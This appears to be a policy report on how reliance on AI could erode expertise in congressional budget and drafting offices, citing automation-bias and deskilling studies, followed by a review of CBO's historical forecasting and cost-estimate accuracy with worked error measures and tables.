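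An AI system that an office relies on could get worse through ordinary events such as outages and model changes. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI tools had unexplained outages of up to three hours during a one-week test with staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. An office can wait out three hours. A change of model is harder to handle, because the system keeps working but gives different answers. If the old version proposed 60 percent take-up for the toy benefit and the new one proposes 52, the score drops from $120 billion to $104 billion, below the committee's hypothetical limit of $110 billion. Someone has to decide which version is right, and an office that has only ever used the system's figures has little basis for choosing.

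The British central government team that built Redbox, an AI assistant for civil servants, retired its code in December 2025. The Department for Business and Trade could carry on because it had spent two years developing its own version, now called DBT Assist, according to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026). A department without its own developers would have had to find another tool.

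### Accepting a machine's wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. If the bias is strong, even skilled reviewers will let errors through, and a loss of skill would lead them to miss more.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the loss came only from the three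 flawed cases, the gap on those cases was about twice as large.

This is probably the closest experiment to an analyst reviewing an AI draft, since the doctors were professionals and knew the advice could be wrong. However, they had 75 minutes for six cases, and no patient was at risk. A CBO estimate passes through several levels of review, and its authors may have to defend it before Congress.

Automation bias seems to be weaker when experts work on tasks that fit their jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and three of the nine found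 much weaker evidence of it under similar conditions. In a military decision experiment described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets made automation bias errors in an estimated 8.3 percent of the easy trials with wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 percent for the general public.

Budget analysts should therefore do better than most experimental subjects, but the difficulty of checking their estimates makes deference to AI more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. A test can usually show whether a doctor's diagnosis is right, but no test can do the same for the estimated take-up rate of a program that does not exist yet.

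Public officials may also be selective about the advice they follow. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran experiments on algorithmic advice in public-sector decisions, some with civil servants. According to a summary of *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants overrode the algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. An analyst who already thinks a program is wasteful might likewise accept a high cost estimate quickly and scrutinize a low one. Readers treat human drafts the same way, so this is more a reason to choose reviewers with different views than an argument against AI.

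Reliance on AI could also make analysts less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people were less willing to withhold judgment when AI advice was available, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Budget rules already force CBO to publish a single number, so its analysts' willingness to say that nobody knows is one of the few ways readers learn how uncertain that number is.

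Some fixes for automation bias work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors received six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three different models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The rating would help less with a mistake that all three models shared.

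### Skill after the AI is gone

Automation bias concerns a person's judgment while they are using AI. The argument about junior analysts depends instead on what people can do after they have used it. The most widely discussed evidence on this comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centers in the three months before and after the centers introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. They counted only procedures performed without the system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 after it.

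The result could have other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures, adenomas per procedure and detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial with a better design found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

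| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI but showed no clear benefit or harm afterward. The trial could have missed a moderate effect, because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The system did not measurably help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

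Trainees may even benefit from using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally, though the study included only six doctors.

This evidence is hard to apply to budget offices. A doctor who uses a detection system still performs the whole examination and decides about each highlighted spot, and so still gets practice, but an analyst who accepts a system's estimate of a take-up rate may skip the reading altogether. Experiments on learning are closer to the analyst's situation because they include people who just ask for the answer.

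Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a series of fraction problems. One randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 11 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, the AI group solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for the control group. The difference came mainly from how people had used the AI.

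| Use of AI, as participants described it | Last three problems solved |
|---|---|
| Mostly to get answers | 65 percent |
| For hints or clarifications | 76 percent |
| Not at all | 89 percent |
| Control group, no AI available | 77 percent |

The groups had done about equally well on a short test at the start, but people chose how to use AI, so their choice may reflect motivation as much as cause a loss. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, and also finds that people asked for more help when asking cost them less. In a larger trial of about 1,000 high-school students, those who practiced mathematics with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better in practice and 17 percent worse on later exams without it, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026).

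These experiments lasted from minutes to months and tested novices on problems with known answers. They support the claim that juniors learn less from work they hand over, but provide little evidence on whether a senior analyst with 15 years of practice would lose what they know. The newest people in a budget office are therefore probably the most vulnerable.

### What civil services have measured

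Governments have mostly measured time saved. In a three-month trial, more than 20,000 British civil servants used AI to draft documents and summarize meetings. The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* reports that AI could save each person that much time a year. That figure doesn't measure whether the participants could still do the work themselves. The government is aware of the risk, and a presentation called *Accelerating AI adoption in the Civil Service* says that "deskilling could be a major risk".

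The Central Bank of Ireland went further and tested quality in a randomized trial with 143 staff. The trial is especially relevant because central banks employ people much like budget analysts. One group answered questions about a long insurance report, and staff with a tool based on GPT-4o scored 17 percent higher than those without it and finished in 33 minutes instead of 50. The other group analyzed a large insurance dataset, and staff with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for colleagues who had only a spreadsheet.

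Current models would do much better on the data task, so the 12 percent loss is out of date as a measure of AI, but it is still informative about people. Many of those who chose the task had technical jobs, yet the group with AI gave more wrong answers than the group without it. Fitzpatrick and colleagues did not test anyone's unaided skill afterwards.

Senior officials disagree about what to expect from AI. The Public Service Research Group's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025) draws on discussions with 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian agencies. UNSW BusinessThink's *GenAI opportunities and risks for the Australian public service* quotes one who asked, "Why improve the candle when you could use a light bulb?" Others thought AI was fundamentally unsuitable for policy work. These are informed opinions from early 2025, and nobody appears to have tested a budget office's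 analysts with and without AI over several years.

### The House's legislative lawyers

In August 2026, people familiar with the House Office of Legislative Counsel, the expert office that turns members' ideas into bills, said that AI was already overloading it. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Politico's report, which drew on interviews with eight current and former officials with experience of the office. Congressional staff and outside groups now draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT and send them to the office. One person who has advised it on technology said that its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it from scratch.

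The mistakes can be expensive. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, gave the example of choosing among a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. A $1,000 deduction saves a family in the 22 percent tax bracket $220. A $1,000 credit saves it $1,000 if it owes that much tax, and a $1,000 grant can also reach families that owe nothing. A sponsor who asked a chatbot for "$1,000 of tax relief" could get any of these, and their estimated costs to the government would differ widely.

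The office has few people to spare to repair AI drafts. In his 2025 *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, its head said the office had a "training bottleneck" because the experts who draft the bills in an area of law also train new attorneys in it. He said that excessive workload already limited teaching and joint drafting sessions with committee staff. Repairing AI drafts could take more of the experts' time away from this work, which may weaken training even though the office itself has not delegated anything to AI.

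According to Burke's figures, the attorneys' average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025, largely because the office hired so many new people. The number of attorneys rose from 47 to 73 over that period, so their combined experience grew from about 730 years to 880. The decline in attorneys with at least 30 years of service, from about nine to about seven, is more worrying. By March 2026 the office had 78 attorneys, 58 percent of them with less than ten years of service.

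AI did not start the pressure. Requests for legislation in the first 60 days of the 2025 Congress were 72 percent higher than two years earlier, and Burke did not attribute the rise to AI. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) traces the decline of expert drafting back decades. Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, used to question staff about their policy choices before he began drafting. From the mid-1990s, the House tax committee required legislative text before it debated a bill, and outside groups supplied more of the drafts. Staff who use a chatbot to turn an idea directly into a bill miss the kind of questioning Hussey provided.

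The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one Republican aide used Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and that the aide's subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses and questions for a hearing. Lawmakers can use hearings to challenge an agency's numbers. If AI wrote both the agency's analysis and the committee's questions, the lawmakers and officials at the hearing might not understand either very well.

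### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress has given up a source of expertise before. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. In 1995, a new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich stopped funding the office, which had cost roughly $20 million a year. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues that Congress should rebuild it so that lawmakers again have their own experts on subjects such as AI.

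The effects of closing the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 are hard to establish, because there is no Congress that kept the office to compare against and lawmakers lost other help in the same period. Noveck (2025) testified that committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office has shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. Part of that decline came before 1995. The Government Accountability Office later took on technology assessments and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, so Congress recovered some of the function after more than 20 years.

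The 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment is better evidence about recovery than about harm. Congress never repealed the law that created the office and could have reopened it in any year by funding it, but has not done so. Restoring the expertise would also have taken longer than restoring the budget, because the staff had moved on. A budget office whose analysts could no longer make an estimate because they had relied on AI might find recovery even harder, since the loss, unlike the closure, would not be visible from outside.

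### A few models for everyone

Official bodies often find mistakes because they disagree with each other. When CBO and the Indian Health Service read the 2019 bill on detainees' medical care differently, CBO's analysts had a reason to consult the people involved. If both had asked the same language model what the bill meant, they might have agreed immediately on a wrong reading. If CBO, the White House budget office, committee staff and outside groups all relied on the same model, they could keep their experts and still stop catching one another's mistakes, because they would tend to make the same ones.

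Dependence on a few suppliers also weakens an agency's bargaining position. Officials who could not produce next month's estimates without a vendor would hesitate to end its contract, even if the vendor broke the federal rules on neutral AI. If the vendor withdrew a model or raised its price, many offices would face the same problem at once.

The Library of Congress, seeking more independence, asked for $5.4 million for its own AI platform, partly to analyze legislative data for CRS. "Without an AI platform of our own, we will be left behind", the acting librarian told a House subcommittee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Such a platform could make it easier to replace one model with another, but people would still have to judge which is better. CRS has shown that it can do this, whereas an office with no experts of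 its own would have to rely on vendors' claims. CRS spent two years testing six language models on 3,000 bill summaries, and its director told a House committee in June 2026 that AI could not yet replace human expertise in legislative analysis, as Legis1 reported.

Reliance on AI is still limited in some institutions. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not more advanced AI tools.

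A slower problem could arise if developers train future models on official analysis that earlier models wrote. Budget estimates are attractive training material because they are public, carefully written and authoritative. Suppose that true take-up in a kind of program is 60 percent, and that each model has a tendency of its own to put it 3 percentage points too low. The first model proposes 57 percent, and agencies publish that figure. If the next model gives published AI estimates half the weight in what it learns, it inherits half the first model's error and adds its own, so it proposes 55.5 percent. In general, if *b* is each model's own error and *w* is the weight it gives to its predecessor's estimates, the error grows toward:

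*b* / (1 − *w*)

The error approaches 6 points when *w* is 0.5. When *w* is 0.8, it approaches 15 points, and take-up appears to be 45 percent. A human analyst who searched the literature would find many official documents in agreement and might not realize that they all derive from one mistaken figure.

These weights are invented, and nobody knows how much future models will learn from such documents. Developers can filter their training data, and agencies could help by labeling AI-generated figures. Actual results also interrupt the loop. If a program pays 6 million of 10 million eligible people, its take-up is 60 percent, whatever the documents predicted. The risk is greatest for bills that never pass and for effects that nobody can observe separately.

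### What analysts could gain

Defenders of AI can point out that budget analysts have handed work to computers before. An analyst can calculate the cost of a family tax credit by hand for three sample records, but not for hundreds of thousands. Microsimulation models automated that arithmetic and let analysts estimate who gains from a tax change at each income level, or how the result changes with a different phase-out. Analysts probably became worse at long calculations on paper, but few people regard that as a loss of judgment.

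The comparison with tools such as microsimulation models works well for AI that writes code or finds studies, but less well when more of the analysis is delegated. People supply the assumptions for a microsimulation model, so they still have to think about how many eligible people will claim a benefit, whereas a language model can propose the assumptions too.

People who use AI at work report that it lets them attempt more. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, 36.9 percent described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12.4 percent described new kinds of work, mainly building and directing AI agents. A budget analyst could similarly test a budget estimate under five economic models instead of one. But these are the developers'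 own accounts, and people doing work that used to be beyond them may not be able to judge the result well.

AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practiced empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. A budget office could use AI in the same way, by having a junior analyst estimate take-up first and the system then identify a missing study or give reasons for a lower figure. TaxProf Blog suggests a similar use in legislation, where staff would discuss policy choices with AI and perhaps recover part of what Hussey's questioning provided.

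The Institute for Government hopes that officials will use the time AI saves them to learn things that no model has been trained on, such as how hospital managers get around existing rules. A budget analyst might visit the offices where people apply for a benefit and see why some give up. Whether this happens depends on managers. CBO has a growing queue and a shrinking staff, so the easiest way to use spare hours would be to produce another estimate.

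### Telling erosion from a change of skills

An analyst who can no longer write a survey-processing program without AI, but who catches more bad assumptions than before, has changed skills and probably improved. Measuring speed or the quality of finished work cannot distinguish this analyst from one who approves whatever the system proposes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) recommends a more useful comparison between how people who learn with AI perform when it is available and when it is prohibited. A budget office could also measure how often analysts catch errors that a colleague has planted in AI drafts.

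| Work with AI | Work without AI | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Unchanged | As many or more | AI has added to existing skills |
| Better | Slower at coding and searching, sound on assumptions | As many or more | Skills have changed |
| Better | Worse on assumptions | Fewer | Judgment has eroded, and the system hides it |
| Unchanged | Worse on assumptions | Fewer | Judgment has eroded for no gain |

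The tests need not take much time. Once a year, each analyst could score an old bill without AI, ideally one whose costs are now known. Planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a take-up rate taken from a program with automatic enrollment. The office would have to remove them before publication. If 50 analysts each encountered four planted errors a year, a drop in the detection rate from 70 to 60 percent would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

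Managers should assess new and long-serving analysts separately, because a strong senior group can hide a weak junior one for years. They could also compare what analysts learn when they work with and without AI. In 2024 two British departments, including the science and technology department (DSIT), commissioned a comparison of evidence reviews prepared with and without AI. A budget office could run a similar exercise and, a month later, ask both teams to explain without their notes which studies were weak and why.

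All of these tests require a baseline. Pedersen and colleagues could compare doctors with their earlier selves because the researchers had begun recording results before the AI was introduced. A budget office that starts recording results only after AI makes its routine estimates will have no record of how well its analysts did the work before.

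## How accurate human budget analysis has been

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has compared its forecasts with outcomes for decades, so an agency that wants to delegate analysis to AI has a human record to measure the AI against. That record is detailed for the economy and the budget as a whole, but much thinner for cost estimates of individual laws, which matter most when Congress votes.

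### Four measures of error

An error is the forecast minus the actual result, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. CBO (2023), in *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record: 2023 Update*, uses four measures. For *n* forecasts with errors *e*₁ to *e*ₙ:

Average error = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

Average absolute error = (|*e*₁| + |*e*₂| + … + |*e*ₙ|) / *n*

Root mean square error = √((*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²) / *n*)

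Two-thirds spread = highest error − lowest error, after dropping the highest sixth and the lowest sixth of the errors

The average error measures statistical bias, the tendency of errors to fall on one side of zero. The average absolute error measures the typical size of a miss, regardless of direction. The root mean square error also ignores direction, but squaring the errors gives large misses more weight. The two-thirds spread leaves out the most extreme misses.

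Suppose a forecaster predicts economic growth for six years, with a recession in the fourth.

| Year | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 percent | 2.0 percent | +0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 percent | 3.0 percent | −1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 percent | 2.0 percent | +0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 percent | −0.5 percent | +3.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 percent | 4.0 percent | −2.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 percent | 3.0 percent | −1.0 |

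The errors add up to zero, so the average error is zero even though every forecast was wrong. The average absolute error is 8.0 / 6, or 1.3 points. The squared errors add up to 15.5, so the root mean square error is √(15.5 / 6), or 1.6 points. Dropping the +3.0 and the −2.0 leaves four of the six errors, which run from −1.0 to +0.5, so the two-thirds spread is 1.5 points.

Without the recession year, the average error would be −0.6 points and the forecaster would look pessimistic. Conclusions about a forecaster's bias can therefore depend on whether the period studied includes a recession.

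CBO also uses its past errors to show how uncertain its current forecasts are. If errors center on zero and roughly follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within one root mean square error of the forecast. In early 2023, CBO forecast average growth of 1.9 percent over five years. The root mean square error of its past five-year forecasts was 1.2 points, so the range was 0.6 to 3.1 percent after rounding. When the average error is at least 0.3 times the root mean square error, CBO instead uses half the width of the range that contains the middle two-thirds of past errors, because bias inflates the root mean square error.

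CBO's forecast ranges are wide even for the near future. In February 2026, CBO (2026) gave a two-thirds chance that unemployment that year would be between 3.9 and 5.4 percent and that inflation would be between 1.7 and 3.7 percent. Its range for average growth in the dollar value of the economy from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036 was 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year. After 12 years, growth at the high rate would make the economy about 32 percent larger than growth at the low rate would, with a correspondingly larger tax base.

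### Forecasts of the economy

CBO published its latest review of its economic forecasts in July 2025. The review compares CBO's two-year and five-year forecasts, some from as early as 1976, with those of the Administration, the Blue Chip consensus (an average of about 50 private forecasts) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs (CBO, 2025).

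The table gives figures from the 2023 edition, which covers two-year forecasts made up to early 2021 and five-year forecasts made up to early 2018. Each cell shows the average error in percentage points, followed by the root mean square error in parentheses.

| Variable | Horizon | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2 years | 0.0 (1.3) | 0.3 (1.5) | 0.0 (1.3) |
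| | 5 years | 0.2 (1.1) | 0.5 (1.2) | 0.1 (1.0) |
| Unemployment rate | 2 years | 0.0 (1.0) | −0.1 (1.0) | 0.0 (1.0) |
| | 5 years | −0.1 (1.1) | −0.3 (1.2) | −0.2 (1.1) |
| Consumer price inflation | 2 years | 0.1 (1.1) | 0.1 (1.1) | 0.2 (1.1) |
| | 5 years | 0.2 (0.6) | 0.1 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.8) |
| Interest rate, 3-month Treasury bills | 2 years | 0.5 (1.2) | 0.3 (1.2) | 0.5 (1.2) |
| | 5 years | 1.2 (1.6) | 0.8 (1.6) | 1.3 (1.7) |
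| Interest rate, 10-year Treasury notes | 2 years | 0.4 (0.8) | 0.3 (0.9) | 0.5 (0.8) |
| | 5 years | 0.9 (1.2) | 0.5 (1.3) | 1.0 (1.2) |

CBO's five-year forecasts of growth and inflation look more accurate than its two-year ones because CBO compares forecast and actual averages over the whole period. In January 2017, for example, it forecast average growth of 2.2 percent for 2017 and 2018. Actual growth averaged 2.6 percent, so CBO (2023) counts a single error of −0.4 percentage points. Over five years, a recession and the recovery after it can partly cancel out. Interest rates, however, drifted downward for decades, so forecasts that were slightly too high after two years were usually further off after five.

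CBO's forecasts were about as accurate as the Blue Chip consensus and slightly more accurate than the Administration's. The comparison with the Administration is not quite fair to either side, because CBO assumes that current law will continue, while the Administration assumes that Congress will adopt the President's proposals.

The forecasters mostly made similar errors. None of them reliably anticipated recessions, changes in productivity growth, swings in oil prices, the long fall in interest rates or the pandemic. Wages also became a smaller share of the economy, and CBO's five-year forecasts of wage growth were too high by an average of 0.9 percentage points a year. Some errors arose because statistical agencies later revised the data the forecasters had used.

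An AI system whose growth forecast matched the Blue Chip consensus could therefore still miss the next recession along with everyone else.

### Forecasts of the budget

Each January, CBO checks its budget projections for the fiscal year that ended the previous September. In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*, CBO (2026) mainly grades the projections it made in June 2024, because it scored legislation against them. Before grading those projections, it adds its estimates of the effects of laws that Congress passed later, so mistakes in those estimates also count as projection errors.

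Revenue in fiscal 2025 was $5.2 trillion, $334 billion more than CBO had projected in June 2024. About a third of the difference came from tariffs. CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion after President Trump raised tariff rates. Under an agreement with the budget committees, CBO does not include a change in administrative policy in its projections until the administration has taken clear, official action. It could not have included the tariff increases in 2024, even if its analysts had expected them.

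| Projection for fiscal 2025 | Revenue miss, all sources | Revenue miss without customs duties | Deficit miss, all sources | Deficit miss without customs duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | $334 billion too low (6 percent) | $216 billion too low (4 percent) | $214 billion too high | $95 billion too high |
| January 2025 | $203 billion too low (4 percent) | $89 billion too low (2 percent) | $101 billion too high | $13 billion too low |

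CBO's January projection overestimated the deficit, but leaving out customs duties turns this into a small underestimate. Leaving them out is a fairer way to judge CBO's analysts, who were not allowed to guess at future tariffs. A lawmaker who relied on the projection to plan for 2025, however, was affected by the whole error. The adjustment is approximate because tariffs also affect income taxes and other receipts.

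Most of the other errors had ordinary causes. Individual income tax receipts were $163 billion above the June projection, partly because incomes and the stock market grew faster than CBO expected. Medicaid cost $66 billion more than projected because more people enrolled and each enrollee cost more. Interest payments were $46 billion lower than projected, mainly because the rate on three-month Treasury bills averaged 4.2 percent instead of 4.8.

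The 2025 errors were ordinary by historical standards. From 1983 to 2024, CBO's revenue projections for the coming fiscal year were too high or too low by an average of 6 percent. Its spending projections have missed by an average of 3 percent since the early 1990s. Its deficit projections have missed by an average of 1.1 percent of gross domestic product since 1985, or about $330 billion in an economy the size of 2025's. Corporate income tax is the hardest major source of revenue to project. CBO's average error for it is 18 percent, and the 2009 projection was more than double what the government collected.

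*Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), a critical report by the spending watchdog Open the Books, lists CBO's errors year by year. The table uses the report's figures for the seven most recent years. Positive numbers mark projections that were too high.

| Fiscal year | Revenue error | Spending error | Deficit error (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | +0.8 percent | −0.1 percent | −0.1 |
| 2020 | −9 percent | −3 percent | +0.5 |
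| 2021 | −15 percent | +4 percent | +3.9 |
| 2022 | −10 percent | −5 percent | +0.8 |
| 2023 | +11 percent | −9 percent | −3.9 |
| 2024 | −1 percent | −6 percent | −1.1 |
| 2025 | −6 percent | −2 percent | +0.7 |

The average deficit error for these years is only 0.1 percent of GDP, but the average absolute error is 1.6 percent and the root mean square error is 2.2 percent. The errors for 2021 and 2023 are the largest on record in each direction and almost cancel out. Errors can also cancel within a year. In 2022 CBO's projections were too low by 10 percent for revenue and 5 percent for spending, so its deficit projection looked fairly accurate.

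Some of CBO's 2023 forecasting error came from decisions it had no way to include. In January 2024 testimony, CBO (2024) attributed about a third of its spending underestimate to administrative actions by the Department of Education and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

Budget projections are less accurate for later years. CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* page reports that its revenue projections were too high by an average of 1.2 percent for the coming fiscal year and 5.6 percent for the sixth year. *An Evaluation of CBO's Projections of Deficits and Debt From 1984 to 2023* (CBO 2024) finds that its deficit and debt projections also tended to be too high. Debt is especially hard to project because errors in each year's deficit projection accumulate. A deficit projection that is too high by 0.5 percent of GDP every year makes the debt projection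 too high by roughly 5 percent of GDP after ten years.

CBO's near-term deficit errors were about the same size as the Administration's. Many long-range errors arise because Congress changes policy after the projections are made. According to the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections* (2019), CBO's analysis of 35 years of baselines found that policy changes were the biggest source of error.

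### Scores of single laws

No similar table of average errors exists for scores, so most evidence comes from individual laws. The estimates below are for the economic stimulus law of 2009, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and the climate and health law of 2022.

| Provision | CBO's estimate | Later figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra $25 a week in unemployment benefits (2009 law) | $39.2 billion | $64 billion | 63 percent higher |
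| Subsidies for marketplace health insurance (2010 law, projected in 2014) | Nearly $1 trillion | $694 billion | About 30 percent lower |
| Expansion of Medicaid (2010 law, projected in 2014) | $802 billion | $873 billion | 9 percent higher |
| Clean vehicle tax credits (2022 law) | $14 billion | About $200 billion | About 14 times as high |

Open the Books reports the figures for the first two laws. The unemployment payment was fixed at $25 a week, so the difference must come from the number of weeks people claimed. The original estimate implies about 1.6 billion weekly payments and the later one about 2.6 billion. A worse job market or a later extension of the program could explain the gap, even if CBO had understood the original provision perfectly. The estimated cost of the whole stimulus law rose much less, from $787 billion to nearly $840 billion, or about 7 percent.

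Forecasts for the Affordable Care Act erred in opposite directions. Fewer people than expected bought insurance through the marketplaces, while Medicaid cost more than expected, partly because a pandemic law increased federal funding and kept people enrolled. In its own review of the first three years of coverage, *CBO's Record of Projecting Subsidies for Health Insurance Under the Affordable Care Act*, CBO found that its 2010 and 2013 projections for both programs were close for 2014 and 2015 but much too high for 2016, as were estimates by several other organizations.

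The result for Medicaid also depends on which estimate counts as the original. In 2010, CBO expected 16 million new enrollees by 2019, assuming that every state would take part. Two years later, the Supreme Court made the expansion optional. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO's Estimates* points out that enrollment still reached 15 million by 2019, with only about three-fifths of states participating. If the other states had enrolled people at a similar rate, the total might have been about 25 million. A 2014 projection could incorporate the ruling, which is one reason to expect it to be closer to actual enrollment.

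The estimate for the clean vehicle credits was the clearest miss. At the maximum credit of $7,500, $14 billion would pay for about 1.9 million vehicles over the decade, while $200 billion would pay for about 27 million. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation attributes some of the increase to the Treasury's treatment of leased vehicles, which opened the credit to more buyers. CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) knew the size of the credit from the bill, but the number of claims depended on how the Treasury wrote the rules and how manufacturers and drivers responded.

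But the $200 billion figure is also an estimate, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate was about $400 billion. Congress ended the electric vehicle subsidy in the 2025 tax and spending law, so nobody will observe what the credits would have cost over ten years.

A study described by the Commonwealth Fund found that CBO substantially underestimated the savings from three older health laws: a 1980s change in how Medicare paid hospitals, the Balanced Budget Act of the 1990s, and the 2003 law that created Medicare's prescription drug benefit. The Commonwealth Fund notes that CBO wants strong historical evidence before it credits a reform with savings, and that it has difficulty estimating the effects of several changes made at once when there is no precedent for how they interact.

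### Why it is hard to grade a score

One difficulty, as the clean vehicle credits show, is that Congress can repeal or amend a law before its results are known. Courts and agencies can change it too. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Forecasting in Uncharted Fiscal Waters* lists several such events that upset CBO's budget projections for 2023, including the Supreme Court's decision to block student loan forgiveness.

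Sometimes even the recorded result is a forecast. The 2025 law changed the student loan program, and the Administration recorded $23 billion less in savings than CBO had estimated. But the federal budget records the expected lifetime cost of a loan in advance. The $23 billion is therefore the difference between two predictions of how much borrowers will repay, and the actual savings will become clear over many years.

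The larger problem is that nobody can observe what the budget would have been without the law. In August 2026, House Budget Committee Chairman Jodey Arrington credited the 2025 law's tax policies for a $50 billion increase in CBO's estimate of non-tariff revenue (House Budget Committee, *New CBO Report Highlights Revenue Gains*, 2026). He could be right, but $50 billion is about 1 percent of federal revenue, and CBO's projections typically miss by 6 percent for many reasons. A strong stock market could produce the same increase under any tax law.

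CBO's $3.4 trillion estimate for the 2025 law averages $340 billion a year, about the same as its average error in projecting the deficit. Comparing the projected deficit with the actual one would therefore reveal little about how accurate that estimate was, and almost nothing about the estimate for a bill that costs $1 billion a year.

A good estimate can also look wrong afterward. The newsletter writer libertylensecon argues in *Hubris in Scorekeeping* that later data cannot prove whether a forecast was the best one available when it was made. The argument concerns growth forecasts, but deposit insurance is an even clearer case. CBO's projections include the average cost of bank failures over time, which will usually be too high in a quiet year and too low in a crisis. When several banks failed in 2023, the FDIC spent $40 billion more on its usual work of resolving them than CBO had projected.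 A budget office that avoided this error by predicting a crisis every year would be less accurate overall.

### Charges of bias

CBO's record tends to draw more criticism when the agency scores a major bill. While the Senate was considering the 2025 tax and spending bill, some Republicans accused CBO of liberal bias and a poor track record, according to The Fiscal Times' *Chart of the Day* (2025).

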